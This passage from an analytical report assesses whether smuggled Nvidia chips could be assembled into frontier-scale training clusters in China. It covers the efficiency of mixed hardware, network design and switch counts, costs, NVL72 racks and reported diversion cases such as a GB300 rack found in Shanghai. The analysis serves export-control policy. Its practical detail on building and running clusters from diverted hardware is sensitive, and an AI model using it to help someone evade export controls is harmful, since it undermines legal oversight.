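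Finally, different chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, for instance because they add numbers in a different order. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four kinds of chip and compared the loss, or prediction error, with that on A100s. The average differences ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%, within the team's 1.5% limit. A run of 300 steps is long enough to expose gross errors, but small discrepancies could matter more over the many thousands of steps in a full run. Two generations of Nvidia chips should agree more closely than chips from unrelated vendors, because they share most of their software.

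### Experiments on mixed hardware

The most ambitious of these tests is also by Tang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1,024 chips, 256 of each of the four kinds, which they identify only by letter. Each stage of the production line used one kind of chip. The chips with the most memory ran the early stages, which store more intermediate results. A search program chose how many layers each kind held.

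The team compared the joint run with the summed output of the four kinds of chip training separately. The joint run reached 104% of that sum when its batch was as large as the four separate batches combined, and 77% when it was the size of one of them. A joint run on 768 chips of three kinds reached 109% and 90%.

The results above 100% partly reflect a weak baseline. The chip with the highest peak speed had only 32 GB of memory, and when it trained alone it processed fewer tokens per second than two of the slower kinds. Placing it in a late stage eased its memory shortage. A larger batch also helps any pipeline, because chips are idle for less of each step while the pipeline fills and empties. A developer cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely without wasting data, so 77% and 90% are safer figures for planning. On 1,408 chips of two kinds, dividing the model's layers uniformly made each step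 26% longer.

Hu and colleagues linked a server of eight Nvidia H200s to one of eight AMD MI325Xs. The mixed pair achieved 98% of the Nvidia server's throughput on one model and 94% on another, figures that make sense only per chip, since the pair had twice as many chips. The AMD server alone had already reached about 97% and 92% of the Nvidia server's throughput, so the result is not clearly better than the Shanghai one. The test shows that two vendors' chips can work together, but it is little evidence about chips of very different speeds. Training often froze during development, and the team warns that dividing the model's layers badly can make the pair slower than the slower server alone.

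Combining Nvidia chips with domestic ones is more relevant to Chinese developers. Wang and colleagues, from Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two other organisations, built a communication library for such clusters and tested it on hardware from four vendors, including Nvidia. The library sends data directly between accelerators, whereas existing cross-vendor libraries copy it through each server's ordinary memory. It achieved 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, a common library of the older kind, and in group operations such as averaging it reached 97% of the bandwidth of a single-vendor cluster. This removes a communication barrier, but the training tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how a large run would perform.

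Strati and colleagues found less benefit from adding old chips. Adding 16 V100s, the generation before the A100, to 16 A100s raised throughput by only 15%, although a V100 has about 40% of an A100's peak speed. Adding 16 more A100s from a neighbouring cloud zone raised it by 87%. In a simulation of training a small language model with 128 of each chip available, their planning program left out all the V100s because they would not have helped. Planning also takes longer with more chip models. With 256 GPUs of each, the program found a plan in 0.3 seconds for one chip model, about 6 seconds for two and 82 minutes for three. A delay of 82 minutes is minor before a run lasting months, but the owner might need a new plan whenever the set of working machines changed.

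### Colossus 1

These experiments used at most a few thousand chips. The best-known example of mixed hardware at frontier scale is Colossus 1, xAI's original cluster in Memphis. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that it had more than 220,000 GPUs of several types by the time SpaceX, xAI's owner, leased all of it to Anthropic. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres.

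Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* reports that Colossus 1 held Hopper and Blackwell chips and some older ones, and that the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones. It says SpaceX had built the other two sites mainly around Blackwell. The article also cites a report by The Information that utilisation at Colossus was about 11%, against 40% at rival laboratories.

Mixing is unlikely to explain all of that shortfall. By the formula, an even mixture of H100s and B200s with no balancing would reduce utilisation from 40% to about 24%. The same reports also cite the distance between the sites and outdated network equipment, and nobody has published how much each factor contributed. Still, SpaceX, which had experienced engineers and Nvidia's support, decided that a mixed site was worth more rented out than in its training cluster. Anthropic planned to use the site mainly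 to serve customers. SpaceX could rent it out because it had a newer, more uniform site for training, which a buyer of smuggled chips might not have.

### How much mixing a buyer would have to accept

A buyer who wants a thousand chips has no reason to mix models, because one large shipment, usually of a single model, can supply the whole cluster.

A buyer who wants ten thousand chips can avoid mixing chip models with some patience, because a few large deals are enough. The buyer could hold out for one model or accept both H100s and H200s. If the deals include other chips, the owner could give each model its own job, with the H100s on the main training run and the A100s and H20s on inference or small experiments. This barely reduces total output, but it limits the largest run to what the largest group of matching chips can do.

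A frontier-scale cluster of smuggled chips would have to mix generations unless one buyer captured an extraordinary share of the trade. If half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, as Epoch AI thinks, and each counts as 2.3 H100s, its median estimate for the year works out to roughly 147,000 Blackwells and as many older chips. A Grok 4-sized cluster would need 64,000 B200s, or 44% of those Blackwells. Because the Blackwells came in more than one version, it would need an even larger share of the B200s. To match that cluster using only H100-class chips, a buyer would need 146,000, nearly all the older chips smuggled that year.

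A cluster that mixed chip generations would need more chips and be harder to run, but it would probably still be possible. If the 77% and 90% efficiencies from the Shanghai experiments held at this scale, the buyer would need between 162,000 and 190,000 H100-equivalents instead of 146,000. An all-Nvidia mixture should be easier to balance than four unrelated kinds of chip. However, those experiments used less than a hundredth as many chips, and nobody has published a comparable measurement at frontier scale.

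## The network that joins the servers

A buyer with enough matching servers still has to connect them. Several companies in China have already built networks for about ten thousand chips and published the designs. Connecting a hundred thousand is much harder, because the network needs thousands of switches and the chips spend more of each training step waiting for data.

### What travels in one training step

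Engineers divide a training run in several ways at once, and each division creates its own traffic. Data parallelism gives groups of chips different text, and pipeline parallelism gives them different layers of the model. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across several chips. Expert parallelism spreads the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model across chips.

| Form of parallelism | What the chips exchange | When |
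|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results, to be combined into one answer | Within every layer |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to an expert, and the results coming back | Within every mixture-of-experts layer |
| Pipeline | Intermediate results, passed to the next group of layers | At the boundary between two groups |
| Data | Gradients, the calculated changes to the parameters | Once per step |

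Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so engineers usually keep it inside a server, on NVLink. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. The eight chips in a server shared each layer, and 16 servers in sequence held one copy of the model. Each copy therefore took 128 chips, and Meta ran 128 copies. Only pipeline-parallel and data-parallel traffic had to leave the server. Meta gave data parallelism the longest routes because it tolerates delay best. A chip can fetch parameters before it needs them and send finished gradients while it calculates the next ones.

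DeepSeek could not copy this layout because the H800's slower NVLink, at 400 GB per second instead of 900, made tensor parallelism inefficient. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company left tensor parallelism out of training and relied on expert parallelism, spreading each layer's experts across 64 chips in eight servers. The heaviest traffic therefore crossed the scale-out network, where each chip had a quarter of its NVLink speed.

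DeepSeek then changed the model to suit the network. Each token uses eight of the 256 specialised experts in a layer, and those eight could sit on eight different servers. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token's data cross the network once per server, and NVLink then carries them to the right chips within that server. This at least halves the traffic in the worst case.

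### How long the exchange takes

The averaging of gradients is called an all-reduce, and its usual form is a ring. Each of N chips cuts its gradients into N pieces. The chips pass pieces around the ring and add their own numbers as they go, until each chip holds one finished sum. They then pass the finished pieces around once more. Every chip sends almost twice its gradients in total, however many chips take part:

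**time = 2(N − 1)/N × bytes per chip ÷ bandwidth**

Nvidia says its communication library uses rings to get the most out of each link. A developer in the forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* quotes the library's test code, which contains the same factor.

If a model with 400 billion parameters is split over 128 chips, each chip holds 3.125 billion gradients, which take up 6.25 GB at two bytes each. Over a link of 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, the all-reduce takes 0.22 seconds with eight copies of the model and 0.25 seconds with 128 copies.

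At Meta's published batch size and speed, a training step of Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds, so a gradient exchange lasting a quarter of a second would be 4% of the step. Meta used four bytes per number while summing the gradients, which raises the figure to about 6%, but much of the exchange can overlap with computation. Even a link of 100 gigabits per second would need only one second for the exchange at two bytes per number. A model like this, which uses every parameter for every token, can therefore be trained over a mediocre network at this scale.

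The exchange takes up a larger share of each step in a larger cluster if the batch stays the same. If 100,000 H100s processed the same batch at the same efficiency, the step would take about one second, but the exchange would still take a quarter of a second. A larger batch reduces that share, but this helps only until extra text per step stops improving the model. Meta saw a mild version of this effect when it doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and kept the batch constant. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

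The formula also leaves out latency, the fixed delay of each hand-off. A ring of 128 chips has 254 hand-offs, which at 10 microseconds each add 2.5 milliseconds. A ring of 100,000 chips would add two seconds. Engineers avoid rings of that size, since only chips that hold the same part of the model need to average with each other. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) analyses an alternative in which chips exchange data in pairs and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. A group of 100,000 chips would need 17 rounds, though each round sends more data.

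Expert traffic is much heavier than gradient traffic. DeepSeek-V3's training speed works out to about 63 million tokens per step. In each of 61 layers, a token is sent to as many as four servers as roughly 7,000 one-byte numbers and comes back from each as 7,000 two-byte numbers. Divided among 2,048 chips, that is up to 160 GB per chip in the forward pass, which would take about 3 seconds of a 20-second step at full link speed. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, sends a similar amount. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a schedule designed to send all of this data while the chips are computing.

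At 100 gigabits per second, the same exchanges would take about 26 seconds, longer than the whole step. DeepSeek-V3 is the best example of a strong model trained on few chips, but the design that made this possible depends on a fast network. A buyer of smuggled chips who hoped to train a similar model with as few chips could not save much money on the network.

### Counting the switches

Large networks of Nvidia servers usually take the form of a tree. Chips connect to leaf switches, which connect to a second tier of spine switches. In a full network, every chip can send at full speed at the same time, so each leaf switch uses half its ports for chips and half for links to the spine. With 64-port switches, two tiers can connect up to 2,048 chips, using 64 leaves with 32 chips each and 32 spines, or 96 switches in total. Three tiers can connect up to 65,536 chips, using 5,120 switches in total.

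For switches with k ports, two tiers reach k²/2 chips with 3k/2 switches, and three tiers reach k³/4 chips with 5k²/4 switches.

| Ports per switch | Two tiers | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 800 chips, 60 switches | 16,000 chips, 2,000 switches |
| 64 | 2,048 chips, 96 switches | 65,536 chips, 5,120 switches |
| 128 | 8,192 chips, 192 switches | 524,288 chips, 20,480 switches |

Doubling the number of ports on each switch halves the number of switches needed per chip and quadruples the number of chips a two-tier network can connect. McClure and colleagues treat 128 ports per switch and links of 400 gigabits per second as realistic for 2026. Zhao and colleagues note that InfiniBand switches typically have 64 ports, while Ethernet switches commonly have 128.

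DeepSeek avoided the third tier by building eight separate two-tier networks, which it calls planes. The first chip in every server joins the first plane, the second chip joins the second, and so on. To send data to another plane, a chip first passes it over NVLink to the chip in its own server that belongs to that plane. Eight planes of 2,048 chips each can connect 16,384 chips with 768 switches, whereas a conventional three-tier network needs about 1,280. Zhao and colleagues tested the planes against a single connected network on the full 2,048-chip cluster. The cheaper eight-plane design trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day, about the same as the 272.5 billion on the single network.

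Besides its share of the switches, each chip normally needs its own network card. In a two-tier network, each chip also accounts for two cables, one from the card to the leaf and one from the leaf to the spine. A third tier adds another cable. Each end of a fibre link has an optical transceiver, which turns electrical signals into light and back. If every link is fibre, each chip requires four transceivers with two tiers and six with three. Using copper cables for the shortest links reduces the number.

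A builder can also install less network capacity between groups of chips than within them. Meta's Ethernet cluster of about 24,000 H100s has full capacity within groups of 3,072, but the top tier, which connects the groups, can carry only a seventh of what the chips could send. Meta's software keeps most traffic inside a group, and the cluster reached the 41% utilisation mentioned above.

DeepSeek had gone much further in 2021. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's cluster of 10,000 A100s, which had one 200-gigabit network card for each eight-chip server and only 122 switches. By the paper's count, a network modelled on Nvidia's own A100 machines would have needed 1,320 switches. The network made up about 3% of the cluster's cost instead of 17%.

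That design suited the models of its time, many of which had fewer than a billion parameters. With 25 gigabits per second for each chip, the 6.25 GB exchange would take four seconds instead of a quarter of a second. The company later decided that a large language model needed a much faster network, and by the time it trained DeepSeek-V3, it had given each server eight 400-gigabit cards, with sixteen times the bandwidth of the earlier design.

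### InfiniBand against Ethernet

InfiniBand comes from the supercomputer industry, and Nvidia is its main supplier. Ethernet is the standard in ordinary data centres, and many companies make equipment for it. For training, operators use a variant of Ethernet called RoCE, which lets a network card read and write another machine's memory directly.

InfiniBand has lower latency than RoCE. Zhao and colleagues found that a 64-byte message between two servers on the same leaf switch took 2.8 microseconds over InfiniBand and 3.6 over RoCE. Across leaf switches, it took 3.7 and 5.6 microseconds. These differences are negligible in an exchange that lasts a quarter of a second. They matter more for inference with DeepSeek's models, where one exchange between experts should ideally take about 120 microseconds, but two microseconds is still less than 2% of that time.

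Congestion is the harder problem for Ethernet. Cloud traffic consists of millions of small flows, which spread evenly over the available routes. As @Scale's *Alibaba HPN* explains, training instead produces a few bursts, each able to fill a 400-gigabit link. Standard Ethernet routing assigns each flow to a route by a fixed formula. If it puts two bursts on the same link, both slow down and delay the whole cluster.

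The large operators each found a way around this. Meta splits the traffic between two chips into 16 flows and uses switches with deep buffers, which hold a burst until the link clears. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance gave each link between switches twice the bandwidth of a link to a server, so that two flows can share it without slowing down. ByteDance also wrote its own congestion control and placed the servers that exchange the most data under the same switches.

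After that work, Ethernet performs about as well as InfiniBand. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models on InfiniBand and the largest on RoCE, and reports that it tuned both networks to equivalent performance for large jobs. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s on InfiniBand ran at 39% to 44% of their 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts the arithmetic, and Meta's 16,384 H100s on Ethernet ran at 41%. DeepSeek's figure is higher than the one-third calculated earlier because it includes arithmetic that the rule of six operations per parameter leaves out. The comparison is not controlled, since the models and chips differ, but it gives no sign that Ethernet is a serious handicap.

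A buyer of smuggled chips who could not get InfiniBand would still have a proven, cheaper alternative. However, it takes engineering time to tune the routing and congestion control, and Meta and ByteDance used large specialist teams to do so.

### What a Chinese buyer can obtain legally

US chip controls focus on processors and the machines that contain them. According to the Commerce Department's notice in the Federal Register (2023), the October 2022 rule covers certain advanced chips, computers that contain them, and supercomputers. The January 2026 rule, in the Federal Register (2026), offers case-by-case review to products below set limits on arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth, both of which measure processors rather than network switches. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule restricts remote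 access to chips and servers.

Selling a switch to a Chinese cluster can still be illegal. The controls on supercomputers apply to an end use, so they can cover an ordinary part if the seller knows where it is going. Exports to companies on the Entity List also need a licence. The same switch could therefore be legal to sell to one Chinese customer but not to another. A seller who knows that the switch will connect smuggled servers has a further reason to refuse.

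Chinese companies have obtained very good networking equipment. DeepSeek's network used 64-port InfiniBand switches and Nvidia's ConnectX-7 cards, both running at 400 gigabits per second. ByteDance built its network around Tomahawk 4 switch chips from the American company Broadcom. Alibaba uses switches with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second. These purchases show that the companies could get the equipment at the time, but not what a licensing officer would decide today.

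Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek's network design had room for 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints", which they don't specify. Most likely, DeepSeek could have built a larger network but ran short of chips, since the H800 came under a licence requirement in October 2023.

Whether China could supply such a network on its own is less certain. Its strongest candidate is Huawei, which makes both telecommunications equipment and AI chips. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Huawei has used its networking expertise to bundle hundreds of thousands of its own chips into clusters, which it says approach the performance of the best American hardware. This is good evidence that a Chinese company can design a network at this scale, but weaker evidence that it could do so for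 Nvidia servers, which Huawei did not design its clusters to hold. It also does not show how many of the switch chips, network cards and transceivers Chinese factories could make without foreign parts.

Ethernet equipment from different makers can work together, so suppliers are easier to replace than with InfiniBand, which offers no comparable choice. Alibaba reduces its dependence on any one manufacturer further by running SONiC, open-source software for switches, in its data centres. If Washington cut off network equipment, a cluster designed around Ethernet would be easier to finish and maintain.

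### The published Chinese clusters

Getting a network of this size to work takes experience, as ByteDance's account shows. By September 2023 the company had a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the A100's generation, connected by three tiers of 64-port switches. On 2,048 chips, the standard software took more than 17 minutes to set up communication before training could start. ByteDance's engineers cut this to under 5 seconds, and to under 30 seconds on more than 10,000 chips. They also found that the same job ran at different speeds on different days, and traced this to about 0.5% of the machines, which were slower than the rest and delayed the whole job. On 12,288 chips they reached 55% utilisation. This is higher than Meta's figure, but ByteDance's chips were older and slower, which put less demand on the network.

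Alibaba's network, HPN, is newer and larger, joining 15,000 chips with two tiers of switches. Sixteen leaf switches serve each group of up to 1,000 chips, and two sets of up to 64 spine switches connect the groups (SONiC Foundation, *SONiC Alibaba Data Center Network Use Case*, 2024). Fifteen groups would need at most 368 switches, compared with nearly 1,200 for a full three-tier network of 64-port switches. Each server has two routes into the network, so one broken link does not cut it off. *HPN* (Qian, Zhai and Cao, 2025) reports that the design made training more than 14.9% faster and that Alibaba had by then run it for over a year.

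In the abstract of a 2024 talk at APNET, a networking conference, Alibaba says the same two-tier design can grow beyond 100,000 GPU nodes. This is a claim about capacity from the company that sells the design, and a cluster of 15,000 is far too small to prove it.

These companies trained their engineers on hardware that was mostly legal when they bought it, and the skill carries over to any other Nvidia servers. Much of the knowledge is also public. DeepSeek has released the software it uses for expert traffic, and all three companies have published papers describing their networks in detail. A small reseller or a regional data-centre firm could read these papers, but would still have to learn how to find the one server in two hundred that slows down the rest.

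### Cost and difficulty at each scale

The table applies these designs to the three cluster sizes. It assumes two tiers for the first two rows, with eight planes for 10,000 chips, and three tiers for 100,000 chips. The costs use Zhao and colleagues' estimates of about $4,400 per chip for two tiers and $7,500 for three. The last column compares these costs with the black-market price of about $50,000 per H100.

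| Chips | 64-port switches | 128-port switches | Transceivers if every link is fibre | Network cost | Share of chip price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 24 | 4,000 | $4 million | 9% |
| 10,000 | 480 | 240 | 40,000 | $44 million | 9% |
| 100,000 | about 7,800 | about 3,900 | 600,000 | $750 million | 15% |

The network for a thousand-chip cluster is a minor purchase. A few dozen switches can connect all the chips in a single two-tier network, and DeepSeek's 2,048-chip design has more capacity than a cluster of this size requires.

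At ten thousand chips, the network adds only about a tenth to the price of the chips. If the buyer had to pay double for every network part, the share would rise to 18%, which would not deter anyone who had already spent $500 million on smuggled servers. The time needed to find faults and tune the traffic is a greater burden than the price. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba would be familiar with this work, but a buyer without an experienced team might connect the servers and then run them at a fraction of their speed.

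At a hundred thousand chips, networking becomes a serious obstacle, though probably not an insurmountable one. The buyer would need several thousand switches and hundreds of thousands of transceivers working together, and would have to solve the problem of short steps described above. The largest published Chinese network of Nvidia chips is less than a sixth of that size. xAI's Colossus, which joined about 100,000 H100s over Ethernet, shows that a network of this scale is possible. But xAI had the manufacturer's help, and the site's utilisation was still low, reportedly in part because of outdated network equipment.

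An order for 100,000 high-speed network cards would be hard to overlook. Each accelerator needs roughly one card, so the supplier can estimate how many chips the customer has or expects to have. If the customer's known legal purchases account for only a tenth of those chips, the supplier and the authorities have good reason to ask about the rest.

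## Rack-scale Blackwell systems

Nvidia's Blackwell NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators by NVLink, nine times as many as an ordinary server, so part of the cluster's network is inside the rack. In November 2026 reporters found one of these racks listed as collateral for a loan in Shanghai, although Jensen Huang had once suggested that they were too big to smuggle. Each rack has the computing power of about 164 H100s, so matching Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take nearly 900 racks.

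### Inside the rack

Nvidia sells the NVL72 in two versions, the GB200 and the newer GB300, which have much the same layout. Nvidia's *Hardware* describes 18 compute trays, each with four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace processors, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. The Grace processors are conventional chips that run ordinary software and feed data to the GPUs. Each tray runs its own operating system, so the rack is 18 computers on a very fast shared network.

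Nine more trays hold the NVLink switches, two chips to a tray. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip, so data pass through only one switch chip between any two GPUs. The 1,296 connections run through a copper backplane at the rear of the rack. Lenovo, one of the companies that build these racks, lists the backplane as four cartridges of cable in protective casings.

Power shelves convert the building's supply to direct current at about 50 volts, which a metal bar at the back carries to the trays. Coolant flows through pipes at the rear and across cold plates on the processors. Lenovo estimates that the liquid removes about 90% of the heat and air removes the rest. The GB200 version draws about 120 kilowatts. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* lists up to 142 kilowatts for the GB300, and Lenovo allows for peaks of 155. A GB300 rack is two metres tall and weighs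 more than 1,500 kg, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Straits Times.

### What the larger NVLink network gains

A Blackwell chip can send up to 900 GB per second over NVLink in either an NVL72 rack or an eight-GPU server, but it can reach 71 other chips at that speed in the rack and only seven in the server. Data for chips outside the rack or server must go through a network card. A GB300 rack has one 800-gigabit card per GPU, which carries 100 GB per second, a ninth of the NVLink speed.

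Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from rack-scale systems, because their tokens travel between chips in nearly every layer. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and limited each token to four of those servers to reduce network traffic. All 64 chips would fit in one NVL72 rack, with two trays to spare, and the limit would be unnecessary.

DeepSeek-V3's published figures allow a rough estimate of the time saved. Its training step took about 20 seconds on H800s, so the same number of B200s at the same utilisation would need about 8.8 seconds. In the worst case, expert traffic in the forward and backward passes is 320 GB per chip. In a rack this could double, because each token might go to eight separate chips instead of four servers, but NVLink would more than make up for the extra traffic. For B300 machines outside the racks, Nvidia sets a minimum of 400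 gigabits per second of network capacity per chip and recommends 800.

| How the 64 chips connect | Time spent on expert traffic | Step time if nothing overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 rack | 0.7 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Eight-GPU servers, 800 gigabits per chip | 3.2 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Eight-GPU servers, 400 gigabits per chip | 6.4 seconds | 15.2 seconds |

DeepSeek's software was designed to send this traffic while the chips were computing. With perfect overlap, all three arrangements would take 8.8 seconds. Depending on the overlap, eight-GPU servers would reduce such a run's speed by 0 to 21% with the faster network, or by 0 to 37% with the slower one. But overlap gets harder as chips get faster. Expert traffic took up about a third of each step on the H800s, and would take up almost three-quarters on B200s with the same network cards.

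Manufacturers claim much larger gains. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, advertises its GB200 rack as 4 times as fast as the H100 in training and 30 times as fast in inference. These are sales figures, and they compare two generations of chip as well as two kinds of network. If the training figure is chip for chip, the B200's faster arithmetic accounts for a factor of 2.3, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the network, memory, number formats and software combined. A proper test would be to run the same model on the same number of Blackwell chips in both layouts.

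It makes sense that inference would gain more, because a model generates one token at a time and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. An exchange between experts that ideally takes 120 microseconds over a 50 GB per second link would take about 7 microseconds over NVLink. Over DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, this would cut the wait per token from 7.3 milliseconds to 0.4 milliseconds. Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold gain is for real-time answers from trillion-parameter models, where such delays matter most.

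Some of this advantage also applies to training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so part of the work is inference. But an operator can generate those answers on many separate machines and often accept slower responses than a paying customer would.

### Huang's claim about size

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighed "nearly two tons", so nobody would put one in a pocket or a backpack. In *NVIDIA’s CEO Claims There’s No Evidence of AI Chips Going Into China*, Zuhair objected that the smuggling trade also included H100s, which were said to be readily available in China, but he thought rack-scale systems were not yet arriving there.

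Weight alone is a poor barrier to smuggling, since freight companies routinely move cars and machine tools as heavy as these racks. In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, into China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* cites a New York Times report that the alleged operation used forklifts and shipping containers. The servers were worth about $540,000 each, so they were probably eight-GPU machines. The case is therefore good evidence that smugglers can handle bulky freight, but not that they had moved any NVL72 racks.

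Size seems to influence what smugglers buy. In December 2025 The Information, citing six unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had obtained several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, a claim that a later section examines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* adds that smugglers and their clients preferred eight-GPU B200 servers to the GB200 NVL72 because they were smaller and easier to transport covertly. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* gives ease of maintenance as another reason.

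Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence for the account and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched". The sources are anonymous, but the preference they describe is plausible and fits the reported sale of 28 Blackwell servers to one Chinese company. If the sources are right, the NVL72's size led buyers to choose a different Blackwell product but did not keep Blackwell chips out of China.

Huang has since dropped the broader denial. He first publicly acknowledged smuggling in Senate testimony in December 2026, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

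### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Reporters entered a serial number from the bank's filings into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model name matching Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72. A second company at the same data centre had described a GB200 server there when it took out a loan in late 2025.

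Gigabyte at first declined to identify the buyer. Two days later it said in a statement, reported in Taiwanese outlet UDN's *彭博追查GB300流入中國大陸*, that the serial number belonged to a sample machine it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 with the necessary export permits. Its spokesman, Vincent Liu, held a press conference the next morning. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte could not explain how the machine had reached Shanghai, and believed it had since sent the same customer more equipment in small quantities.

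Gigabyte had a signed promise that the hardware would not go to restricted destinations. Malaysia offered little further protection because, as its government admits, it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026).

Liu also questioned the report itself, pointing out in UDN's *伺服器遭轉賣上海？* that the press had found a serial number in Shanghai, but nobody had yet verified that the rack was there. He wanted to hear from the customer before deciding whether someone had forged the number or moved the machine. A borrower could list hardware it did not have, but a forger would have needed the serial number of a real GB300 rack, and this one went to a country through which Nvidia hardware has often reached China. The rack is probably in Shanghai, though only a physical inspection could confirm this.

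There may be more than one rack. At the roughly $67,000 per chip that a Chinese company reportedly paid for B200 servers, 72 chips would cost about $4.8 million, a third of the loan. Alternatively, the bank may have accepted other assets as collateral, or a smuggled rack may cost far more than the same number of chips in servers. Bloomberg notes that the filings cover only hardware offered as collateral, so the site could contain more.

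### Getting a delivered rack to run

Bloomberg describes the Shanghai rack as installed but doesn't report its performance. A relocated rack needs more than a power connection to run at full speed, and a lender can accept a rack as security whether or not it works well.

Lenovo assembles its cooling systems at the factory and tests them again in the finished rack, so that a customer can put the machine straight into service. A diverted rack makes at least one more journey after that test, and vibration or rough handling could undo some of the factory's work. Each compute tray connects at the rear to the NVLink backplane, the power bar and the coolant pipes. If a tray sits slightly out of line or a connector is damaged, some of the tray's GPUs could lose their links to the rest of the rack.

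A fault in an NVLink switch affects all 72 GPUs in the rack, whereas the equivalent fault in an eight-GPU server would affect only eight. Every GPU is connected to every switch chip, so one failed switch chip removes one link from each GPU, or about 6% of its NVLink bandwidth. Losing a whole switch tray removes 11%.

Unlike an air-cooled server, a liquid-cooled rack can leak. The coolant runs close to a power bar rated for 1,400 amperes, and Nvidia fits leak detectors to the trays and the rack. The flow rate also has to match the coolant's temperature. A Lenovo rack needs 59 litres a minute if the coolant arrives at 25°C, but 177 litres at 45°C. Lenovo offers a service in which its engineers set the flow rates and check the cooling once the rack is in place.

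The software also has to treat 18 computers as one machine. Nvidia's Fabric Manager program sets up the NVLink routes, and its IMEX program lets GPUs in different trays use each other's memory. Both have to work across the whole rack before a developer can benefit from the larger network.

None of this requires rare equipment. Lenovo requires customers to have equipment such as a lift, an air compressor, a pump, coolant tanks and a spill kit ready for a service visit. Supermicro sells cooling units that pass a rack's heat to the surrounding air, so a building without a suitable water supply can still house a rack. Spare parts and expert help are harder to get. Lenovo asks for the rack's serial number before it provides support, so the owner of a diverted machine has good reason not to call. Lenovo also advises customers who want next-day repairs to keep spare trays equal to 2% of their order.

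A capable Chinese team could probably get one rack running anyway. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins even more accelerators than an NVL72, so China has engineers who understand machines of this kind. The Information's sources say that dealers have taken apart eight-GPU servers and rebuilt them in China, though that is a simpler job. An owner with only one rack could also spend weeks getting it to work by trial and error. Smugglers reportedly preferred machines that are easier to maintain, which suggests that they expected racks to be difficult but not impossible to run.

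### From one rack to hundreds

The table converts the three cluster sizes, and the cluster needed to match Grok 4 in 100 days, into Blackwell hardware. It counts every Blackwell chip as a B200.

| H100-equivalents | Blackwell chips | NVL72 racks | Eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 440 | 6 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 4,400 | 61 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 44,000 | 611 | 5,500 |
| 146,000 (Grok 4 in 100 days) | 64,000 | 889 | 8,000 |

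Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a standard building block of eight GB200 racks. A thousand H100-equivalents would take about six racks, less than one block, and a company that had managed one rack could reasonably hope to manage six. Matching Grok 4 would take about 111 blocks, and the owner would no longer have weeks to spend on each rack.

A cluster built from racks still needs a large scale-out network too. Every GPU has its own network card, and 64,000 chips would fill a three-tier network of 64-port switches. NVLink keeps the expert traffic inside each rack, but the gradients have to cross the whole cluster. At Lenovo's 2% rate for spares, the owner would also want about 320 spare compute trays and 160 spare switch trays, which would probably all have to come through the same illicit channels as the racks.

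Supply is the more immediate limit. The 17,544 GB300 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported would fill about 244 racks, a little over a quarter of the number needed, and nobody has shown that any of them went to China. The one rack with a documented trail was a sample, which a customer can lose track of without much notice. An order for hundreds of racks would get far more attention from the manufacturer. An unnamed person at a server company told UDN that Nvidia makes the final check on who may buy, so Nvidia would also review such an order.

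### Blackwell chips in eight-GPU servers

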